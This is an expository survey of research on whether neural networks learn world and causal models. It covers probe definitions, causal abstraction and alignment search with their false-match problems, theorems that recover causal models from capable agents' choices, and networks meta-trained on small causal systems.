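Many studies ask whether a network has a "world model", which can mean much less than a causal graph. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a minimal definition based on probes. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁ the part of the network up to some layer. The layer contains a world model if

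g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world and g is a simple function, usually a linear one, that reads this description from the activations. For a robot vacuum cleaner, w is a real living room, α(w) is the camera image and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read φ(w) directly from the input. An estimate of air pressure that merely copies the barometer would fail.
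- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read φ(w) from the output. A network trained to report the pressure has to represent it, so finding it there is unsurprising.
- It is *causal* if the model determines the output, or at least some aspect of it.

The condition about inputs is hard to meet because counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear maps of geography and social relations. A probe that finds geography in a language model may therefore be finding structure that was already in the data. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function and retraining the probe. If the probe does as well as it did on the original network, the network's training did not produce the result.

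Li and colleagues illustrate partial causality with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed this unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The unit controlled the sentiment of the text but not each character. A world model can also be *local*, meaning it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local world models.

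A network could meet all these conditions without encoding any causal relationships, because the definition covers the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work. Networks that track the board in the game Othello, for example, can qualify this way. Li and colleagues call a probabilistic causal model a much stronger kind of world model.

Researchers still have not agreed on what a world model is. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines one as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It also warns that the term's meaning varies so much between fields that results often can't be compared. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires more, including beliefs about hidden states and predictions of how the environment changes under intervention. This definition is closer to a causal graph, but a network could meet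 it by predicting each new state as a single block, without separate variables and arrows.

### A swap inside an adding network

Causal abstraction is the most developed method for testing whether a network uses particular variables in a particular order. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm as a causal graph, guesses which activations correspond to each variable, and checks whether editing a variable has the same effect as editing its corresponding activations.

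In the example that Geiger and colleagues used to introduce the method in 2021, a network receives three numbers and outputs x + y + z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location inside the network and then adds z. To test this, a researcher performs an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
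2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at the location that supposedly holds S.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but put the saved activations at that location.

The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location had no influence, the output would still be 6, and if it held the complete total, the output would be 15. But the network would also output 12 if the location held x + z, because each source number is three more than its base number. A source input of (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the output would be 12 if the location held x + y and 15 if it held x + z. The full test therefore covers every pair of inputs, or in practice a large sample.

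The general requirement is

τ(network run with edit i) = algorithm run with edit ω(i)

where τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. If this holds for every relevant edit, and each of the algorithm's variables has its own separate group of units, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The algorithm can have far fewer arrows than the network has connections.

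This method tests a hypothesis about the network's computation, and x + y is a step in a calculation rather than something in the outside world. A graph of the computation is also a causal graph of the world when the algorithm describes how the world produced the data. This is the case in the main experiment by Geiger and colleagues. They trained two networks on pairs of sentences that a program had labelled by whether the first implied the second. The program worked out each label by combining the relations between words and phrases up a tree. On a hard test, a network based on the language model BERT was right in 88% of cases and a simpler recurrent network in 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the program's tree, but gave no sign that the recurrent network did.

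### Looking along a different axis

Networks often spread one variable over many units, and one unit can contribute to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network has two internal units and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes p and q.

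Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Replacing p should change the answer from false to true:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with p swapped after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The network always computes "p and q" correctly, but swapping h₁ alone does not give the predicted answer. Rotating the pair of activations back by 20 degrees makes one coordinate p and the other q. If the researcher then swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the original rotation, the network gives the predicted answer.

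In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swaps change the network's output as they would change the algorithm's. The researcher then measures accuracy on new swaps.

Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. It found variables for "the first two match" and "the last two match" with 100% accuracy. In a language model that judged whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal", the search also found an apparent variable for implication with 100% accuracy. But that variable consisted of two parts, each identifying one of the words. The model had carried both words forward without yet computing the relation between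 them. The search can therefore score perfectly on a variable that the network has not yet computed.

### When the search supplies the answer

A rotation is a limited kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

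- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why. Because the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate from them whatever the algorithm needs. It can then supply activations that make the rest of the network produce the right output. In the garden, such a map could match the same network to an algorithm based on L → B and to one based on B → L, so a high score would not be evidence for one over the other.

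The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In an untrained network, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy on the same-or-different task. In untrained language models, they reached 100% on a task about names, where the model has to work out that if there are two people, Kristi and Juana, and Kristi is giving a mango to one of them, the recipient must be Juana. An untrained model has no method for working this out, so the map must have learned to do it.

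One reply is to allow only linear maps. Most layers begin by taking a weighted sum of activations, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can read. On the names task, accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. But some small networks store sequences in ways that no linear map can separate, so a researcher using only linear maps would miss those variables. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and non-linear maps a dilemma and compare it to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe may be.

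Another check is to test the map on new inputs. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply to the theorem on this kind of test. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but argue that only some of these matches explain anything. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out "same" or "different" for each pair, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map fitted only to shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. Their reply saves the method by requiring swaps to work on new inputs as well as familiar ones.

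The simplest check is to compare the trained network with an untrained one, which requires no theory of how networks store information. If a type of map scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of anything the network learned.

### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map doesn't remove the problem. Its example is a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with a hypothetical unit added that records whether the subject is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. But a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls the verb. When two subjects differ in gender, swapping along the combined direction pushes the model towards "is" or "are", so the model appears to choose verbs by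 gender.

The researchers produced this false match in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding any units. They needed a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, but they also prove that a pure rotation can produce false matches under stricter conditions.

More worryingly, swaps can work even when the search hasn't found the variable a model normally relies on. This happened with carrying in addition, a variable researchers had good reason to expect. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units column. If a model does this too, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the search found a two-dimensional part of the activations where such swaps worked. But removing that part only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. The model may still carry when it adds, because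 networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts and the carry might also exist in another form.

The 2026 study also mapped how moving activations around the two-dimensional part changed the output. For a genuine variable (whether a verb's subject is singular or plural), singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the false matches, ordinary inputs differed along one direction but all lay in a neutral region, and moving activations at right angles to that direction changed the output. Researchers who claim that a network uses an encoded variable should therefore check whether swaps work, where ordinary inputs lie, and what happens when the variable is removed.

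## Causal models recovered from the choices of capable agents

Researchers can learn what an agent knows about the world from its choices, without looking inside it. If somebody pushes a barometer's needle down and a gardener still turns on the sprinkler, the gardener probably doesn't think that moving the needle causes rain. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that if an agent chooses well in enough situations, its choices determine a model of its environment. These theorems meet only the weakest of the three standards of evidence, which is that a researcher can compute the model from the agent's behaviour, but they apply to agents with any architecture and training method.

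People often cite the older good regulator theorem for a similar conclusion. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves only that a regulator can keep an outcome as predictable as possible by responding to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model. Richens and Everitt object that the mapping can be trivial. A machine that always leaves the sprinkler on keeps the soil perfectly predictable, so it would count as a model of the garden even though it responds to every state in the same way.

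### Coping with every intervention

Richens and Everitt exclude such cases by requiring more of the agent. Their agent makes one decision and tries to maximise a utility. In the garden example, it decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. As before, turning it on is worth 0.6 in any weather, and leaving it off is worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher wants to find out how pressure, the barometer and rain influence each other.

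The first theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The researcher knows which variables exist and how the utility depends on them and on the decision.
- The decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility. This holds in the garden because the sprinkler doesn't change the weather. Wet soil needs no variable of its own, since rain and the decision determine it.
- No single decision is best in every state of the environment.
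- The agent decides optimally under every *local intervention* and every mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as forcing the pressure low or swapping rain and no rain. It may also hide an observation from the agent. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities.

The agent is told which intervention or mixture of interventions is in force, but it can't train under those conditions first. Telling the agent this doesn't weaken the theorem, because an agent that performs well without the information could ignore it.

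Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, one variable might affect the spread of another but not its average, and the expected utility might depend only on that average.

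### Where the decision flips

The proof recovers each probability by mixing two interventions and finding the mixture at which the best decision changes. Suppose the researcher wants to know how likely rain is at low pressure, and the gardener can't see the barometer. With probability q, somebody forces the pressure low. Otherwise, somebody prevents rain. The two decisions are then worth

sprinkler off: 0.8q

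sprinkler on: 0.6

The gardener should leave the sprinkler off when q is above 0.75 and turn it on when q is below 0.75. The researcher doesn't know the probability of rain, x, but can find where the gardener's choice changes by trying many values of q. At that point 0.75x = 0.6, so x = 0.8.

In general, the flip comes at

q* = 1 / (1 − Δ/Δ′)

Here Δ is the expected advantage of one decision over the other under the first intervention, and Δ′ is its advantage in the state that the second intervention forces. In this example, leaving the sprinkler off has an advantage of 0.2 at low pressure and −0.6 without rain, which gives 1/(1 + ⅓) = 0.75. The researcher calculates Δ′ from the utility function, observes q* and solves for Δ.

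More queries of this kind reveal the arrows:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Flip at q = | Implied chance of rain under the first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force low pressure | Prevent rain | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Force normal pressure | Force rain | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Push the needle down | Force rain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Push the needle up | Force rain | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The first two results differ, so pressure influences rain. This excludes the chain R → L → B, which fits the garden's records equally well. The last two results agree, which excludes the chain B → L → R. If that chain were correct, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of rain to 0.66, and the gardener would leave the sprinkler off. The researcher can also recover the probability p of low pressure by solving 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, which gives p = 0.3.

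The arrow from pressure to barometer matters to the gardener only because the reading is a clue, so the researcher now lets the gardener see the reading. With probability q, somebody forces low pressure and rain; otherwise, somebody pushes the needle down and prevents rain. After a low reading, the chance of rain is 0.9q/(0.9q + 1 − q). The gardener's decision flips when this chance reaches 0.6, at q = 0.625. If the first intervention forces normal pressure instead, still with rain, the decision flips at about q = 0.94. Only the forced pressure differs between the two cases, so the reading must depend on the pressure.

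For larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that the utility depends on directly and works back through their causes. At each step it fixes all the other variables to separate direct causes from indirect ones. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's responses to interventions already contain information about interventions. Surprisingly, a single observed decision reveals how hidden variables influence each other.

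### Agents that make mistakes

A less capable agent may change its decision at the wrong point. Suppose the gardener's choices can fall short of the best expected utility by up to 0.04, a shortfall called regret. In the first query, the gardener's decision may then change at any q between 0.70 and 0.80, and the researcher will estimate the chance of rain to be between 0.75 and 0.86. Halving the limit on regret to 0.02 narrows the estimate to between 0.77 and 0.83.

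Richens and Everitt prove that this pattern is general. When the regret δ is small, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to δ. The researcher may miss arrows whose effects are smaller than the possible error, but a cautious version of the method never adds a false one. Conversely, someone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can use it to choose with small regret, for any utility that depends on the model's variables.

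The test of the method used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. A program made the decisions instead of a trained agent. It calculated the best decision but chose at random whenever the worse one was within the regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The method therefore tolerates sizeable errors in the decisions, at least with two variables.

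The assumption that an agent's decisions don't change its environment excludes most of what robots do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is a robot in an industrial plant that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. They also identify conditions under which the full causal model, and the best policies for other agents in the same environment, can be recovered from the choices of one such agent.

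### Goals in place of interventions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that stays in one environment and receives many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The researcher tries to recover these transition probabilities, which make up a world model in the reinforcement learning sense.

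A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The researcher's queries are either-or goals. Take a robot in the blocks world whose attempts to stack a block succeed with probability 0.8. It can meet the goal in two ways:

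- press the left button, then make ten attempts of which at most k succeed
- press the right button, then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed

The goal specifies the action that counts as an attempt, so the robot can't fail on purpose. Its only real choice is which button to press. When k is 7, the right button is better because the probability of more than seven successes is 0.68. When k is 8, the left button is better because the probability of at most eight successes is 0.62. The switch happens at the median number of successes, and the researcher uses it to estimate the probability of success as (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75. With 100 attempts, an optimal robot switches at k = 80 and the estimate improves to 0.795.

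Each attempt adds two subgoals and the button press adds one, so 100 attempts make a goal of depth 201. For an agent with failure rate δ, the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.8, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.042. For a much worse robot, with δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.13. If that robot kept the same failure rate on goals of depth 20,001, the limit would fall to 0.013. An agent that often fails at very long tasks can therefore still reveal an accurate model. The limit is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit for the better robot is 0.0033, more than three times P, so that robot could be capable by this standard without having learned that the event ever happens.

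An agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities if its goals concern only the next state. To meet such a goal, the agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whether the probability of reaching a given state is 0, 1 or anything in between, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value. An agent that pursues only such goals can therefore be optimal without a world model.

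Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using goals of several depths and agents trained on different amounts of experience. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovery still worked because their average performance was good. However, these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover an existing model, but not whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

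### Average performance, hidden states and stored values

Three papers from 2026 relax the conditions or use a different kind of evidence. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the failure limit for every goal with a limit on average regret, and allows agents that choose partly at random. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better side wins with probability u and the other side with probability 1 − u, an agent that picks the worse side with probability w has a regret of

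δ = w(2u − 1)/u

With u = 0.7, a regret of 0.05 means the agent picks the worse side about 9% of the time. Low average regret therefore makes wrong bets rare, except when the two sides are almost equally good. To estimate a transition probability, the researcher adds up how often the agent bets on "more than k" across all values of k. One part of the estimate's error shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and another is proportional to the average regret.

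*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices but requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet can have a failure rate of one half, and its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't fully see the state they are in. The theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing useful. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and no other way of moving does better. Only the first choice, between the two sides of the bet, requires knowledge. The agent needs that knowledge because the goals refer to the real states of the environment. If they referred only to its observations, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

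Nayebi states the goals for such agents in terms of future observations. A single even bet shows only whether an observation has a probability above one half. To find the probability itself, the researcher offers a choice between betting on the observation and entering lotteries with different chances of winning. The result is a set of predictions about what the agent will observe after various actions, which may not identify the hidden causes. Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret must remember enough to tell apart two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets.

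Many agents trained by reinforcement learning also compute Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transition probabilities from these numbers. For state s, action a and goal g, accurate Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

The sum is over possible next states s′, where r is the reward for reaching s′, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. An agent normally learns Q from experience of the environment. The researchers instead take Q as given and solve for P.

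Q-values for one goal may not be enough to work out where each action leads. In a maze, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the Q-values for that exit can't show which of them a move leads to. Q-values for a second exit may distinguish them. In a finite environment where actions have random effects, the theorem requires at least as many suitable goals as there are states. Without randomness, one goal is enough if its rewards give every state a different value.

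The experiments often needed fewer goals than that. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal gave an almost perfect model when movement was predictable, four were enough when wind sometimes disturbed it, and 20 were enough when the agent could also be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on four goals that rewarded only positions. Using the recovered model instead of the simulator, they then trained near-optimal policies for reaching particular speeds. This suggests that the agent's Q-values contained information about movement beyond its own goals. But an agent with Q-values can choose the action with the highest one without predicting the next state.

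### Arrows and counterfactuals that remain open

Nayebi notes that even a perfect transition model does not, in general, determine the arrows between variables at the same moment. Suppose the state of a garden each morning consists of the pressure and the barometer reading. An agent could know the probability of every combination tomorrow, for each action it might take today, and still not know whether the pressure affects the reading (L → B) or the reading affects the pressure (B → L), because both graphs can produce the same probabilities. The model predicts the effect of pushing the needle if that is one of the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent may be unable to predict what would happen when somebody else pushes it.

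Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own theorem. Coping with interventions on every variable requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanged environment. The 2025 theorem therefore requires a more ordinary ability of the agent than the 2024 theorem does, but it recovers less of the graph.

Nayebi's other limit concerns counterfactuals. Suppose a robot's quick move succeeds with probability 0.8 and its careful move with probability 0.9. The robot tries the quick move and drops the block. If the careful move fails only when the quick one would also fail, it would have worked here with probability 0.5. If the two moves never fail in the same circumstances, it would certainly have worked. Both cases have the same transition probabilities, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from choices that reveal only those probabilities. To answer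 counterfactual questions about actions with random effects, the researcher needs an SCM that specifies how the same background variables affect both actions.

This matters more for explanation than for planning. A planner can choose the careful move by comparing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but explaining whether the block fell because the robot hurried requires the counterfactual. The 2024 theorem has the same limit, since it recovers a graph with probabilities but not the equations behind them.

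### From a recoverable model to a mechanism

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because anyone who has one can compute the other. The phrase describes what a researcher could work out from many queries. In the garden example, the gardener only turned the sprinkler on or left it off. The researcher varied q, found the value at which the gardener's choice changed, and divided 0.6 by 0.75 to get 0.8. The proof doesn't show that a network in the gardener's place would represent 0.8 or use it to decide.

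A list of actions can also carry information about the world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) start from complete ignorance about an environment with n states and m actions, and calculate how much we learn about it from a policy that is optimal for one reward. The answer is exactly n log₂ m bits. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits about an environment with 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Storing the policy as a table with one action per state takes exactly the same number of bits, so Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model.

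Richens and colleagues answer the objection that their model exists only in the researcher's calculation by comparing their algorithm with studies of a network's internals. Those studies also infer a world model from a recovery map, such as a probe that reads the state of a game from activations. The algorithm is a recovery map that starts from the policy instead. It is the same for every agent and needs no examples of the right answer, whereas a researcher has to fit a probe to known states, which can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. Richens and colleagues add that the activations determine the policy, so the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must also encode the world model.

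The comparison with probes is fair because a fixed algorithm can't learn the answer itself, whereas the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained networks did. The inference from the agent's policy to its activations is weaker, because a policy covers the agent's responses to all goals. When the robot receives the goal with k = 7, its activations only have to determine which button it presses. The algorithm estimates the robot's success rate by comparing many runs with different values of k. The network's weights must contain enough information to produce all those runs, but the activations in any one run need not contain the success rate in a form that a probe could read.

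Richens and colleagues also warn that tests based on internal interventions may be circular. Such a test relies on the agent responding sensibly when someone changes its internal picture of the world. They argue that, by the 2024 theorem, assuming an agent copes with interventions comes close to assuming it has a causal model. But a researcher who edits activations doesn't have to assume that the edit will work. A success is informative because the edit can fail, as it did when Geiger and colleagues looked for their program's tree in a recurrent network.

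Richens and colleagues prove that a policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with it. Cifuentes's random wanderer, for example, never plans a route, yet its first choices reveal every transition probability.

Explaining an action also requires knowing the agent's own beliefs, which may be false, whereas the theorems are about recovering a model of the true environment. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm can recover the agent's own model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. For example, it could recover the model of a gardener who believes that barometers bring rain and acts accordingly. However, applying this result to a network assumes that the network has a model to recover.

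### How far real agents meet the conditions

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. The treatment may have cured certain diseases and caused side effects, and the doctor has to assess patients correctly without first experimenting on them. A doctor who can do this for every possible treatment must know how the diseases and symptoms affect one another. Real doctors and networks cope with only some changes. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed after a single change, so under the theorem, its success in normal levels is no reason to think it has a causal model of the game. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer interventions to reveal only part of the graph.

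The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the direction of a causal arrow, no training method can guarantee low regret under all interventions. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions involves a hidden causal discovery problem.

The goal-based theorems also have demanding conditions. They assume an agent can pursue goals such as pressing a button and then succeeding in at most 57 of 100 attempts, which Harwood and colleagues call unnatural. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals in the theorem's statement. Cifuentes simplifies the goals further, to choices such as "succeed r times in a row or fail s times in a row". If P is the probability of success on each attempt and an optimal agent prefers the first option, then Pʳ is at least (1 − P)ˢ. Varying r and s narrows down P.

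Letcher and colleagues provide some evidence from agents that were not built to satisfy a theorem. Agents that performed better also yielded more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Part of this correlation is expected from the method, because accurate Q-values lead to both good actions and, through the equation, accurate transition probabilities. The result therefore supports using performance to predict how accurate a world model researchers can recover, but it doesn't show whether the agents ever computed a next state.

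## Networks trained on many small causal systems

A researcher who invents a causal system knows every arrow in its causal graph. Several groups have therefore generated many small systems, trained a network on most of them and tested it on the rest, where they can compare each answer with the correct one. With many systems, they can also train a probe for a single arrow.

### Learning to experiment by trial and error

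In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its activations. Every episode used a different graph with five nodes. Arrows ran from lower-numbered nodes to higher-numbered ones, and each of the ten possible arrows had a weight of −1, 0 (no arrow) or 1, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. The researchers kept 408 of these for testing. Each node's value was the weighted sum of its parents' values plus a little noise. One node without parents was always hidden from the network, so it could act as an unobserved common cause.

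The network first spent four steps gathering information. The environment then set one visible node to −5, and the network had to pick the visible node with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the node it picked. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights during training, but the researchers froze them for the test. Anything the network learned about a new graph therefore had to be stored in its activations.

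The experiment compared three kinds of information, which correspond to Pearl's three levels:

- **Observation.** The network chose a node and saw a case in which that node happened to have the value 5. It earned more than the best possible player who knows all the correlations and nothing else. The advantage appeared only when the node set to −5 had parents, which is when correlations mislead.
- **Intervention.** The network set a node to 5 and saw the result. It did clearly better than the observing network when a hidden common cause affected the node in question, but only slightly better over all graphs.
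- **Counterfactuals.** The final question reused the noise from the last information step, so the network could gain by inferring that noise (the abduction step in Pearl's sense). It beat the intervening network only when several nodes tied on average and the noise decided between them.

Causal reasoning would produce all of these differences, but a network can solve the intervention task without a graph. Because the effects are linear, setting a node to −5 does the opposite of setting it to 5. A network that has tried all four visible nodes can recall the relevant trial and pick the node that had the lowest value in it. This requires only a table of effects, not the causal paths that produce them. Dasgupta and colleagues chose −5 to prevent the network from reusing memorised results, but the network can still reuse them by reversing their sign. The observation task is harder to solve with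 such a table, although the fixed order helps because a network can learn that no node ever affects a lower-numbered one.

*A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery* (2022) removes some of this doubt by requiring its network to output an estimate of the causal graph. The network's weights are again frozen while it does this, and it can make only a limited number of interventions. In a toy experiment, it learned to use interventions to tell different structures apart.

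### Learning to experiment from recordings

These networks carried out their own actions during training, but Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to experiment just by copying recordings of an expert. They argued that it could if the expert first intervenes on every variable and then uses the results to reach a goal. The first stage is a routine that the network can copy on any system. It then has the same information as the expert, so it could in principle choose actions equally well.

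The systems had five variables, A to E. For each episode, a program put the variables in a random causal order, made some independent and gave each of the others one or two parents from earlier in the order. It gave each arrow from a parent to a variable a random weight between −2 and 2. A variable's value was the weighted sum of its parents' values plus noise, with negative results shrunk to a fifth of their size. An action set one variable to 4 or −4. After five experiments, a cue indicated which variable to maximise.

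In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make them correlated. This restriction left 1,277 possible graph structures. In the tests, D always lay on the strongest route to E, and in the harder condition, setting D was the best way to raise E. A network that had learned fixed facts about the variables would not set D when E was the goal, because not setting it was right in every recording. Each variable had its own inputs and actions, so the network's design did not build in the assumption that D works like the other variables. The network still earned close to the maximum reward in both conditions.

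Simple rules can also earn a good reward in these systems, so the researchers compared the network's final actions with four of them:

| Rule | Action it chooses |
|---|---|
| Value | Repeat the experiment that left the goal variable highest |
| Change | Repeat the experiment that changed the goal variable most, reversed if the goal fell |
| Total correlation | Set the variable with the steepest regression slope to the goal |
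| Partial correlation | The same, but controlling for the other variables |

The network's actions matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any rule's. The gap was smaller in fully linear systems, where the rules often agree with the expert.

The comparison excludes these four rules but not others. Suppose D affects E with weight 1.5, A affects E with weight 0.9, and there is no noise. If the expert tests D at −4, E would be −6, but negative values are divided by five, so the result is −1.2. Testing A at 4 gives 3.6. The "change" rule therefore chooses A, although setting D to 4 would give 6. A slightly better rule would multiply negative results by five before comparing them, and it would choose D without any record of how the variables connect. Lampinen and colleagues measured actions and rewards, not activations, so we can't tell from their evidence whether the network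 used a graph or a well-tuned rule of this kind.

In follow-up tests, networks that could only watch the system before pursuing the goal did much worse than those that could intervene. Networks trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277 did worse on the new arrows, and those trained on 195 did poorly. Networks trained on linear systems still earned more than 75% of the maximum on non-linear ones. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations absent from the recordings.

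### What explanations added

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which the causal variable is invisible. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features matters in each episode. The agent gets a reward for picking up the object that is unique in that feature. In the first three trials, it has a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. For example, it can make an object the only square one, then pick it up to see whether it gets a reward. In the final trial it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

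During training, the network also had to predict a written explanation of each result, such as that shape was the feature that mattered. Networks without this extra task learned the game much less well. Explanations had an even larger effect when the recordings did not show which feature earned the reward. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

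The last test used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four written episodes of the game in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the researchers then tested it on the third. It succeeded when the episodes included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not without them. It also needed to see the expert test every feature. Normally the expert tested colour, shape and texture, in that order. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the right feature, prompts in which texture was never the answer contained no texture experiments, and the model did far worse on texture.

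### Copying the wrong cause

Learning from recordings can also fail badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating a person and sees both the road and the dashboard. In the recordings, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. If the researchers cover the dashboard, the same network learns to respond to pedestrians instead.

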